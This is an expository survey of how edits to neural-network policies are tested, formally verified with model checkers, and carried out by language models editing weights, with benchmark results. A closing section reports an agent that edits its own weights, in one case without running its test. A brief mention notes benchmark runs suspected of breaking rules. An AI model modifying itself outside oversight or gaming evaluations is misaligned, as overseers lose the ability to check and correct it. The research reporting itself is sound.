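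The test tasks must also use the edited weights. Zhang and colleagues ran 360 episodes with changed cameras, lighting and other conditions, and the 65-row edit altered no outcomes. But none of the instructions contained an edited word, so the episodes didn't test how the agent handles those words in other sentences. With two smaller word edits, one episode changed from failure to success. Those instructions also lacked the edited words, so the cause must have been variation in the simulation.

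A third measure is the edited policy's agreement with the old one. The tester records the states that the old policy visits, gives each state to both networks, and counts how often they choose the same action. This needs no new episodes, and the simulator's noise doesn't affect it. The tester needs a separate count for states where the edit was meant to change the action, because disagreement there is the intended result.

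How closely a policy agrees with its edited version depends on what the tester compares. In the toy policy from the start, raising the run constant from 1 to 4 lowered the chance of jumping on clear ground from 0.27 to 0.02. Running has the higher logit there both before and after the edit, so comparing only the highest-scoring actions would show perfect agreement on clear ground. Comparing the probabilities would reveal the change.

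Two policies can also agree at most steps and still produce very different episodes. If they have a 99% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, they have only a 13% chance of completing a 200-step episode without a disagreement. After the first disagreement, the edited agent may enter states that the recordings don't contain. The unedited MountainCar policy always pushed right, so its recordings could not have included the left wall where the edited car got stuck.

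Testers can reduce this gap by also comparing the policies on states that the edited agent visits, and by starting some episodes in rare or dangerous states. Agreement in a new state doesn't prove that the edited policy is safe there, since the old policy may never have encountered that state and may choose badly in it. Any set of recorded states is also incomplete, so knowing what the edited policy will do in every state requires reasoning from its weights.

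## Proving what an edited policy will do

Even a large test covers only the episodes that someone ran. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, studied a simulated car whose controller did nothing unsafe in 1,000 test runs. When they calculated a region containing every state the car could reach, they found that the car might become unsafe after three steps.

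A proof can show, by calculation instead of by sampling episodes, that an edited policy meets a requirement in every situation a model of the environment allows, including situations too rare to turn up in a test. The proof applies to the real environment only if the model is accurate.

### A chain of three states

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which lists the environment's possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. A fixed policy selects one action in every state, so the only randomness left is the environment's. The result is a Markov chain, in which each state has one set of probabilities for the next state.

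Suppose a robot has to cross a corridor, and the requirement is that it reaches the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99. There are three states: in the corridor, at the goal, and collided. The last two end the episode. In the corridor, the robot can go fast or slow:

| Action | Reaches the goal | Collides | Stays in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
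| Slow | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.498 |

Let p be the probability that a robot in the corridor eventually reaches the goal. A policy that always goes fast either gets there in one step or stays in the corridor and faces the same chances again, so

p = 0.90 + 0.08p

which gives p = 0.90 / 0.92 = 0.978. This policy violates the requirement. If an editor changes the weights so that "slow" has the higher logit, the equation becomes p = 0.50 + 0.498p, and p rises to 0.996. The edited policy meets the requirement, and nobody had to run it to find out. In a test of 100 episodes, the fast policy would have had an 11% chance of succeeding every time.

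A model checker does the same calculation for larger models, with one equation for each state. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, Storm, which can also compute the best probability that any policy could achieve.

### Writing a policy and checking it

Gross combined Storm with language models that write and edit the weights of small policy networks, mostly out of ReLU steps and conjunctions. The procedure has three stages, none of which uses gradients:

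1. The language model receives the environment's code, the requirement and the shape of the network, and writes every weight. It also lists 5 to 20 states with the action it intends in each. If the network's actions differ from these, the language model gets up to two chances to correct the weights.
2. Storm computes the best actions in every state where the outcome is still open. The language model sees up to 200 states in which its network does something else, and edits the weights. After at most five rounds, the program keeps the most accurate network.
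3. Storm computes the probability that the policy meets the requirement. If this is too low, the language model receives the probability, the network's actions in up to 200 reachable states and one simulated episode, then edits the weights again. After at most five checks, the program returns the best network that Storm has checked.

Gross tested this in three environments:

| Environment | Task | States | Weights in the network | Best possible probability |
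|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 17 | 100 | 0.822 |
| Transporter | Complete two taxi jobs without running out of fuel | 8,560 | 1,606 | 1 |
| Stock Market | Turn a capital of 5 into 50 | 14,551 | 1,347 | 1 |

On Frozen Lake, even the best policy succeeds with probability below 1, because the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. No edit could achieve a success rate of 0.9 there, and running the model checker would show this before any weights were edited.

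Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote three policies per environment. All 18 policies reached the best possible probability before any editing. This is a strong result for writing policies, but it gives little evidence about repairing them. The language models wrote and then edited these networks, and none was trained by reinforcement learning. Gross leaves the repair of trained policies to future work.

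### The edit that raised accuracy and broke the rule

The third stage mattered in a further experiment with the taxi. Until it had finished both jobs, the taxi was never to carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. Four of the six transporter networks from the first experiment already obeyed this rule without being required to, and the other two always broke it. When Gross included the rule in the requirement, all six new runs ended with a policy that met it with probability 1.

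In one of these runs, by DeepSeek, the first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of states. DeepSeek then edited the weights to correct the mistakes, which raised that share to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, a further edit brought the probability back to 1.

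A policy can choose the correct action in almost every state and still always fail, because accuracy counts every state equally and the taxi visits only a few. Storm's model for this requirement has 6,880 states, so a network with 98.4% accuracy could be wrong in up to 110 of them. One wrong action on the taxi's route can leave it short of fuel. The first network, by contrast, made most of its mistakes in states that the taxi never reached.

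Even perfect accuracy wouldn't guarantee success. Gross counts an action as best if the taxi can still be certain of meeting the requirement afterwards. Driving out of the gas station passes this test, and so does driving straight back in, because the taxi refills its tank each time it leaves. A taxi could therefore drive in and out forever, making no mistakes by this measure but never completing a job. Gross doesn't report whether a wrong action or such a loop caused the failure.

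The feedback that led to the repair didn't mark which states were responsible, so the language model had to work them out from the environment's code. It succeeded on its first attempt, but this was the only one of 24 runs in which the third stage had anything to repair. In another run, the second stage fixed an initial network that had always failed.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the stated requirement. Gross took the six transporter networks written for two jobs and checked them, unchanged, on a version of the task with three. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1. The other two did so with probability 0, although Storm had verified that both completed two jobs with probability 1.

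The number of completed jobs is one of the network's inputs. In the two-job version, the episode ends when this number reaches 2, so the first result did not depend on what the network would do after that. Gross suggests checking a policy on a family of related models and passing any failures back to the language model.

### Checking edits to trained policies

Model checking also works on policies trained by reinforcement learning. In *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) trained agents with deep Q-learning, which learns how much future reward to expect from each action. They zeroed all the weights that carry one chosen input into the network and used the model checker Storm to compute the effect.

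| Environment | Requirement | Input removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Complete two jobs | Passenger's horizontal position | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | Cross the road | One position input | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Avoidance | No collision in 100 steps | Agent's horizontal position | 0.68 | 0.25 |

These probabilities contain no sampling error. A test would need more than 2,000 pairs of episodes to reliably detect a change as small as the one in Freeway. An editor can check the same edited network against as many requirements as they like, so this method can measure side effects as exactly as target effects. The edits were crude, and none was meant to improve the agent.

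A model checker can also estimate what an edit would achieve before anyone knows which weights to change. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a PPO policy to schedule repairs for three bridges. The method replaces one action with another wherever the policy chooses the first, then recomputes the probabilities. If the swap doesn't help, there is no point in looking for weights that would produce it.

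### Computing the smallest change

Older methods compute the new weights instead of having someone propose them. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for the smallest change to the weights that would correct a network's output on a list of inputs. In its worked example, the last two hidden units have activations 0 and 2, and the outputs are −2 and 2. The aim is to make the first output at least as large as the second.

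Only the weights from the second hidden unit matter, because the first unit is at 0. These weights are −1 to the first output and 1 to the second. Changing both to 0 makes the outputs equal, and no edit that changes each weight by less than 1 can do the same. The search is restricted to one layer because changes in different layers multiply each other, which makes the problem much harder.

They tried the method on a network from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The network broke a rule that called for a weak turn or none in certain encounters. They corrected one known violation, searched for another, and computed a new edit to correct both. After several days they stopped the program, which was still checking the third edit. Some violations were gone, but they had no proof that the network obeyed the rule. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement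 Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that loops of this kind produce a safe policy if they finish, but may never finish.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) made the calculation much faster in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. A weight in a ReLU network affects both how strongly units respond and which inputs switch them on. Sotoudeh and Thakur use two copies of the network. The first determines which units are on, and they edit only the second, which computes the output. Because an edit can no longer switch units on or off, the output changes in proportion to any change in a single layer. A linear program can then find the smallest sufficient change to that layer, or prove that none exists.

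Repairing the last layer of the same ACAS Xu network, which has 13,350 weights, took 21.2 seconds. The repair provably enforced the rule about weak turns on ten flat slices through the space of possible encounters, each containing infinitely many points. None of 5,466 sampled inputs that had been correct became wrong, whereas ordinary fine-tuning broke 650. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the ten slices. The other 290 remained because the rule applies to a five-dimensional region and the proof covered only the slices.

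The smallest change to the weights does not necessarily cause the smallest change in behaviour. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives an example in which raising one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects one input and breaks another. Proofs like Sotoudeh and Thakur's don't cover inputs outside the specification, so an editor still has to test those.

### From single decisions to whole episodes

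A network can choose an acceptable action for every input checked and still lead the agent into an unsafe state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise checks, which examine one decision at a time, from multi-step checks, which follow the policy and its environment together. A car can be a safe distance from an obstacle but already moving too fast to stop in time, so correcting its action at that point would not prevent a collision.

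Kresse and colleagues' repair method, ReachECO, deals with this by working backwards. It calculates which states the controller could reach at each step. If some are unsafe, it looks for other actions that would avoid them. If it finds none, it goes back a step and tries again. It then chooses one action for each small region of states, so that the corrections work together and the controller stays close to the original.

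The method repaired all five cruise controllers it was tested on. For about 96% of the states in which a closing car could still avoid a collision, it proved that the repaired controllers would never hit the vehicle in front. For the controller that had passed 1,000 test runs, it changed the action in 39 regions and completed a proof in 42 seconds. The original controller may already have been safe, because the calculation overestimates the set of states the car can reach.

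The repair adds exactly zero to the controller's output outside the chosen regions, which is a stronger guarantee than was possible with the gated units in robot policies. But these controllers are logic circuits, and the repair adds circuitry to them rather than changing the weights of an ordinary network.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, used proofs to guide further training of decision-tree policies, which choose actions through a series of threshold tests. When a proof failed, they resumed PPO training from the states that led to the failure. In 53 of 60 runs on a version of MountainCar, they turned a policy that had failed the check into one that provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. A check like this would have caught the starting position from which Kundu's edited car backed into the wall.

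König and colleagues also found that high reward was a poor guide to safety. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they could not prove that any of the policies with near-maximal reward was safe for 200 steps. For one of these policies, they could prove safety for only 27 steps.

### What the proofs depend on

Small errors in a model can reverse a result. If the slow robot's chance of colliding at each step were 0.006 instead of 0.002, and its chance of staying put were 0.004 lower, its probability of reaching the goal would be 0.50 / 0.506 = 0.988, and it would fail the requirement. Storm can work with ranges of probabilities instead of exact values, which helps if the editor knows how wrong the model might be.

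Often nobody proves what an edited policy will do. The model checker Storm calculated that the bridge policy had a 3.5% probability of violating its safety requirement over 20 years, when the lowest possible probability was 0%. But Gross had made up the rates at which the bridges deteriorate, so neither figure applies to real bridges.

The number of states also limits what can be proved. Storm needs an equation for every state that the policy can reach, and each new variable multiplies the number of possible states. The largest model in Gross's experiments with language models had 16,496 states. ReachECO and VESPA handle continuous positions and speeds by grouping states into regions, but the researchers tested them only on systems with a few such variables.

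Gross's networks were small because the language models had to write out every weight as text. Storm itself barely limits their size, because all it needs from a network is its action in each state. A robot policy with billions of weights could supply those actions too, but Storm would also need a list of all the camera images the policy might receive and the probability of each one following another, which nobody can provide.

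Policies with memory are even harder to verify. The Sokoban network's next move depends on activations carried over from earlier steps, so a model would have to include those activations in the state. Marzari and colleagues say existing methods for such networks rely on strong assumptions and are difficult to scale, and they list transformers as an open problem.

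## How reliably language models find and write the edit

For most policies, nobody can prove what an edit will do, so how much to trust it depends partly on how the editor found it. Since November 2026, the editor has often been a language model. The model might find an edit by working out what the weights compute, recalling a solution to a familiar task, or trying changes until the score rises. There is least reason to expect an edit found by trial and error to work in untested situations.

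### Eight experiments, few attempts

Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of neural networks and asked it in plain English to say what the networks did, repair them or write new ones. In some experiments Astra saw only rows of numbers. In others it could analyse the weights with Python, and in two of those it could also run the network on a limited number of practice batches.

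| What Astra had to do | Result | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a policy plays | 4 of 4 right | 4 answers |
| Say what shape an image generator draws | 3 of 3 right, though it drew filled shapes as outlines | 3 answers |
| Name the language a small text model learned, from its middle layers | 6 of 6 right | 6 answers |
| Repair a policy for driving a car | Success in all 1,024 episodes | 1 edit |
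| Write policies for three simple video games | Beat PPO after 100 million steps in all three, and after 500 million in one | 1 network per game |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | With 50 practice batches, won 70–79% of games against a PPO network of equal size | 1 network per budget |
| Pick the flatterer from a pair of language models | 0 of 4 from weights alone, 3 of 3 after seeing where the models direct their attention | 7 answers |
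| Improve a small language model's mathematics | 7.9% to 48.1% with 50 practice batches | 1 edit per budget |

The team released every prompt, reply and test result. Maier counts the game players Astra wrote as well measured, like the repaired car, because the team tested them over at least a thousand episodes. Those tests measure how good each network is, but not how often Astra would write one as good, which someone planning to rely on Astra needs to know.

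Maier also doubts that the game-naming test required much of Astra. The prompt labelled each input channel by its role, such as the agent or the obstacles, and the first layer's weights followed the layout of the board. Astra could infer a paddle from the agent channel's weights, which lay along the bottom row, and answer Breakout.

### Naming a task from the weights

Kundu repeated the game-naming test with Claude Opus 5.5 without those clues. The four Atari policies had the same shape, their inputs were the console's 128 bytes of memory with no labels, and Claude received no list of candidate games. Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man.

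Claude identified Freeway mainly from the output layer, where every action that moves up had a large positive bias. For Pong and Breakout, it found the few bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to published lists, which it remembered, of what each byte means. In Breakout, for example, the weights showed that the policy depends on byte 99, but Claude had to recall that this byte holds the ball's horizontal position. In Ms. Pac-Man it also found the important bytes, but it recalled no list that matched them, and its most common answer was Breakout. Its stated confidence averaged 0.71 on right answers and 0.23 on wrong ones.

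An editor in that position could cut the policy's connection to an important byte but wouldn't know whether the byte tracked a ghost or the player.

Kundu's other test used four standard control tasks: CartPole, MountainCar, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Networks for these tasks normally have different shapes, so Kundu added dummy inputs and spare actions to give them all eight inputs and four actions, which happened to be the shape of a LunarLander network. Claude named the right task in only 7 of 20 attempts, and five of those correct answers were for the real LunarLander policy. Including further runs with the hidden units reordered, it answered LunarLander 26 times out of 28.

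Kundu tried again with ten inputs and five actions, which turned out to match a lesser-known multi-agent benchmark. Claude named the benchmark in 21 of 28 runs. It was right in 6 of the 20 main attempts.

The weights contained evidence against these answers. In the first CartPole network, each real action appeared twice, so the logits came in nearly identical pairs. Claude noticed the pairs every time but mistook them for the lander's two side engines. In the second version, it was right in all seven runs where it mentioned unused inputs and wrong in all 21 where it didn't. In one of the seven, it reasoned that the weights on an input that is always zero never receive a gradient, so they must still look as they did before training. Claude can evidently make this kind of inference, but usually settled on a familiar answer first.

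### What the controls can detect

Kundu gave Claude ten untrained networks to test whether it was only guessing from a network's shape. Guessing from shape alone would have produced a task for these too, but Claude recognised all ten as untrained, often from the exact range of their random starting weights. Its answers therefore depended on the weights to some extent, even when they were wrong.

Kundu also reordered the hidden units of the trained networks, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it so that the network behaved exactly as before. Claude named 6 of 8 reordered Atari policies correctly, about the same rate as with the originals. This control was too easy, because reordering hidden units changes the order of an input's weights but not their values. For example, (0.1, 2.5, −0.3) might become (−0.3, 0.1, 2.5), which makes no difference to a reader looking for inputs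 with unusually large weights. Kundu suggests reordering the inputs instead, so that they no longer match any remembered list.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* applied this stronger kind of control to the outputs of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 was given the weights as text and had no tools. One classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence and correctly identified that four of the outputs behaved differently from the other six.

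The study then reordered the outputs. Claude correctly calculated the new positions of the two groups, but it recalled the class names in the standard CIFAR-10 order, so it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. When the study scrambled the weights, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.8%, Claude's best guess for the dataset was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Claude also described a network that classified satellite images with 99.6% accuracy as one trained on animal photographs, and interpreted an output as "frog" although the feature favouring it responded most to trees.

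The study concludes that Claude combines accurate local arithmetic with assumptions about familiar datasets. Most of the study's results come from single runs, and it didn't test editing.

Its description doesn't fit everything Claude can do. Kundu also gave Claude the middle layers of small text models and a Python session for multiplying weight matrices, but prohibited it from running the network. Claude had to find copying heads, parts of the model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and repeat what came next. Finding one requires tracing how parts in different layers work together. Claude's list included the strongest copying head in all 15 runs. It also said in every run that the model had learned English, although ten runs used models trained on Python code or on Japanese in Roman letters.

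This suggests that claims about which weights feed which unit are more reliable than claims about what the unit represents, which an editor needs to check against the agent's actual observations.

### Finding mistakes by running the network

A language model can have the right plan and still get a sign wrong. Kundu asked Claude to write control policies starting from weights of zero, and allowed it either 5 or 25 practice batches of 32 episodes each. The first versions of both Acrobot policies turned the joint the wrong way and failed in every episode of the first batch. Claude worked out the error from the recordings, and the finished policies scored about −84, compared with a median of −283 for those it wrote without practice. PPO reached −76 after five million steps.

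In one Breakout run, Claude had five practice batches, the last of which revealed a sign error. Claude saved a correction that it could no longer test, and the new policy never served the ball. That policy scored zero in all 100 test episodes, whereas the best version Claude had tested would have averaged about 32 points. Two further runs with 25 batches reached 185 and 92 points, compared with 27.5 for a policy trained with PPO for ten million steps.

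These policies also depended less on memory. Without practice, Claude's LunarLander policies chose the same action as the textbook controller about 90% of the time. With 25 batches of practice, the policy agreed with the controller 67% of the time and scored higher.

### Seven editors working alone

Repairing a large robot policy is harder because the editor must also work out what is going wrong. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* gave seven new Claude Opus sessions one task each, all on the robot policy π0.5, which had learned by imitation. Each session could read the weights, record activations and run the robot on practice starts, but got no help from the researchers. It could try up to two edits and then submit one, or submit the policy unedited.

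| Task | Practice successes, of 32 | Submitted | Held-out successes, of 64 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cube, then the banana, in the bowl | 4 to 10 | Edit | 11 to 27 | 0.004 |
| Pick up the glasses | 12 to 18 | Edit | 18 to 27 | 0.12 |
| Put the mustard in the left bin | 6 to 9 | Edit | 8 to 11 | 0.61 |
| Put the cube left of the bowl | 5 to 3 | Unedited policy | | |
| Pick up a flat box | 0 to 0 | Unedited policy | | |
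| Stack three cubes | No candidate | Unedited policy | | |
| Stack the yellow block on the red one | No candidate | Unedited policy | | |

Only the first edit passed. The glasses edit may have helped too, but 64 pairs of episodes are too few to tell. The four editors that submitted the unedited policy were right not to submit a change that hadn't worked in practice.

The editors may have been wrong that no edit would work. The researchers clearly improved performance on two of the same tasks, putting the cube left of the bowl and picking up the glasses, with an edit that copied the effect of a clearer instruction. The editors for those tasks had access to the same weights but found no comparable edit. The language model alone can't explain the difference, because a Claude Opus session working with the researchers also built their edit. That session started from recorded decisions and a wording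 known to work.

The editor that passed also seems to have fixed only a symptom. Its gated edit corrected the command to the gripper, but the robot still misread the instruction.

### When the answer depends on unseen data

Seven tasks are too few to show where language models usually fail. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) ran a much larger test called WEBench. It contains 210 kinds of task on small networks, with at least three versions of each. GPT-6 Astra attempted each version once. It could write analysis programs and run a network up to 50 times, but it couldn't train anything or adjust weights to reduce a measured error.

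Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 versions, or 83%. Its results divide sharply according to what someone would need to know to get the answer right. In the table, a repair undoes damage to a network, and an edit changes its behaviour on some inputs while preserving it on others.

| What determines the right answer | All tasks | Repairs | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 59 of 59 | 15 of 15 |
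| The weights and a stated statistical model | 256 of 271 | None | None |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra never sees | 514 of 742 | 25 of 79 | 23 of 43 |
| Total | 1,218 of 1,461 | 84 of 138 | 38 of 58 |

Astra never failed when the weights alone determined the answer, even with unusual activation functions or calculations that ran for a million steps. On tasks where a repair had to work on unseen photographs or other real data, Astra passed less than a third of the time. One such task was to repair a classifier whose last layers had been trained on wrongly labelled photographs. Of the 243 failures, 241 involved weights that a network had learned from data.

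Editing a trained policy is usually like the task in the third row, because the result depends on observations that the editor hasn't seen. Writing a known rule into a small network is closer to the first. Most of the learned networks in WEBench processed images or simulated data, so the percentages won't carry over directly to game agents or robots, but language models showed the same division when they edited game agents and robots.

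In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, Astra had relied on a false assumption that it hadn't checked. For example, it treated a non-linear network as linear, or assumed that two networks with similar weights would behave alike. It generally had room to check, since an attempt could include 90 replies and the median attempt used nine. In five groups of tasks with failures, programs of 2 to 30 lines solve most versions, so the right edit wasn't always complicated.

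The overall pass rate of 83% depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. They made tasks harder step by step to find where Astra's success declined, which lowers the score. They also left out 149 failures because nobody had shown that a permitted method could solve those versions of the tasks. Counting them would reduce the pass rate to 76%.

Newer models may overcome these limits. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave seven other language models 30 versions of the ten tasks on which Astra had done worst. Accuracy rose sharply from Astra to its successor, Astra 6.2, which also did better than the other six. Some rise was likely anyway, because a model's worst tasks tend to include some on which it was unlucky. All the commercial models solved every version in which someone had constructed the weights by hand, but they differed, again, on those involving unseen real data.

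### Telling an impossible edit from a hard one

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests whether a language model can recognise when an edit is impossible, which WEBench does not test. Five of WeightBench's 42 tasks include both edits that are impossible, because the network never learned the necessary skill, and edits that are difficult but possible. The language model has to say which are which.

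The three Claude models tested scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each of these tasks, about the same as guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. An editor that can't tell a workable repair from a hopeless one may abandon the first or keep working on the second. The robot editors had an advantage because they could run the policy and see whether a change helped.

On the other tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 for reading networks, 0.86 for writing them and 0.57 for repairing them, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74, 0.83 and 0.40. Each score measures the improvement an edit achieves, with a deduction for damage to other abilities, rather than how often edits succeed. A loss of ten percentage points in those abilities lowers the score by a fifth. The scores are lower bounds because runs suspected of breaking the rules count as zero until a person reviews them. Even so, results on both benchmarks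 suggest that repairing a learned network is harder than writing a new one.

### Two edits to the same language model

Language models have also edited the same network in different ways and obtained similar scores. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small language model in the last of the MIT experiments, tends to repeat itself until it reaches its output limit. In Kundu's tests, 93% of its answers to the MATH-500 problems reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), and every answer that finished was correct. An edit that just got the model to stop could therefore raise the score a great deal without improving its mathematics.

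Astra's edit subtracted a direction associated with looping. Wang and colleagues note that the prompt had named looping as a possible problem. To find the direction, Astra wrote short artificial texts with and without repetition, which worked considerably better than using the model's real answers. Astra then took about eight hours and 28 practice batches to choose which weights to change and by how much. Barry describes this as solving a linear program by trial and error, and notes that a standard solver needs only a couple of runs of about a minute each.

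Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same model and a prompt that didn't mention looping. Claude spotted the looping in its first practice batch in all three runs. It considered removing an internal direction but decided that the one it could measure mixed looping with ordinary reasoning, so it changed the output instead. With 25 and 50 batches, it made "Wait", the word that usually began the repetition, less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely. It also multiplied all the logits by 0.6 or 0.68.

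A language model divides its logits by a temperature before it applies softmax, so multiplying the logits by 0.68 at a temperature of 0.6 has the same effect as raising the temperature to 0.6 / 0.68 = 0.88. If two words have logits of 3 and 0, the probability of the less likely word rises from 0.7% to 3.2%, which makes it easier for the model to break out of a repeated phrase. The multiplication also strengthens a penalty on words the model has already used.

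To see how much this mattered, Kundu tested the model with only the multiplication. IFEval, in the table, tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | IFEval | MATH-500 answers reaching the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.7% | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude's edit with 50 batches | 58.1% | 54.2% | 32.7% |
| Only the logits multiplied by 0.68 | 20.9% | 52.2% | 79.0% |

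The multiplication accounts for 28% of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. As Claude correctly explained, the multiplication amounts to a change of temperature, so much of the improvement was available from a sampling setting, without editing any weights. Someone who knew only that the edit changed 6,144 weights and that both scores rose by more than 30 points could easily miss this and conclude that Claude had repaired a fault in the model's reasoning.

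Astra's edit fixed the same fault without this step, so the score is poor evidence for either explanation of how the fault arises. In both studies, the language models also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, but neither succeeded.

The size of the gain was hard to predict as well. Astra's edits reached 12.3% on MATH-500 with 10 practice batches, 14.1% with 25, and 48.1% with 50. Claude's reached 51.4% with 10. Each figure comes from one editing run, so the jump in Astra's results could be due to the extra practice or to a luckier choice of edit.

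An editor's practice score can also rise while accuracy on new questions falls. Hennara and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to improve the same model at mathematics questions with pictures, with answers limited to 256 tokens. About two-thirds of the answers reached the limit before finishing, so Claude made the model more concise. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points, with large uncertainty, on practice questions Claude had set aside. On a private test from a different collection, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1%. Claude had correctly identified what limited its practice score, but Hennara and colleagues think the harder questions in the private test needed the reasoning that the edit had cut out.

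### An agent that edited itself

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that edits its own weights. The model is open, has 27 billion weights, and acts as an agent carrying out household tasks in a simulated home described in text. After a period of work, called a "day", it spends a "night" studying its record and trying changes to its weights, without using gradients or a second model.

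On the night that produced the successful edit, the agent found that 1,366 of its 4,418 practice steps had achieved nothing because its reply reached the length limit before it chose an action. It looked for a direction in its activations that separated concise replies from truncated ones, and changed one weight matrix along that direction. It then ran 13 tests comparing edited versions with the unedited one on the same tasks and random seeds.

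A final check used 256 practice tasks that the agent hadn't been able to use earlier in the night. The share of wasted steps fell by 6.3 percentage points, so the edit was kept. On separate held-out tasks, with 48 random seeds for each, the edited agent completed 45.2% of episodes, up from 41.6% before the edit. It still wasted 39.5% of its steps, down from 45.9%.

This was the only edit the agent kept in four nights. On another night, its own small tests showed more completed tasks, but the reserved tasks didn't confirm the gain, so the agent withdrew the change. Fan and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement, but the experiment shows one lasting improvement rather than a series that builds on itself. The two nights after the successful one started from the improved weights, and neither produced another improvement.

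Smaller models from the same family kept no edits. The model with 2 billion weights performed the tasks too poorly for a test to measure anything. The one with 4 billion tested its changes, found none that helped and withdrew them. The one with 9 billion changed itself without running a test, because it had written its test request into a variable that nothing would read and then waited for the results. Its edit failed the final check.
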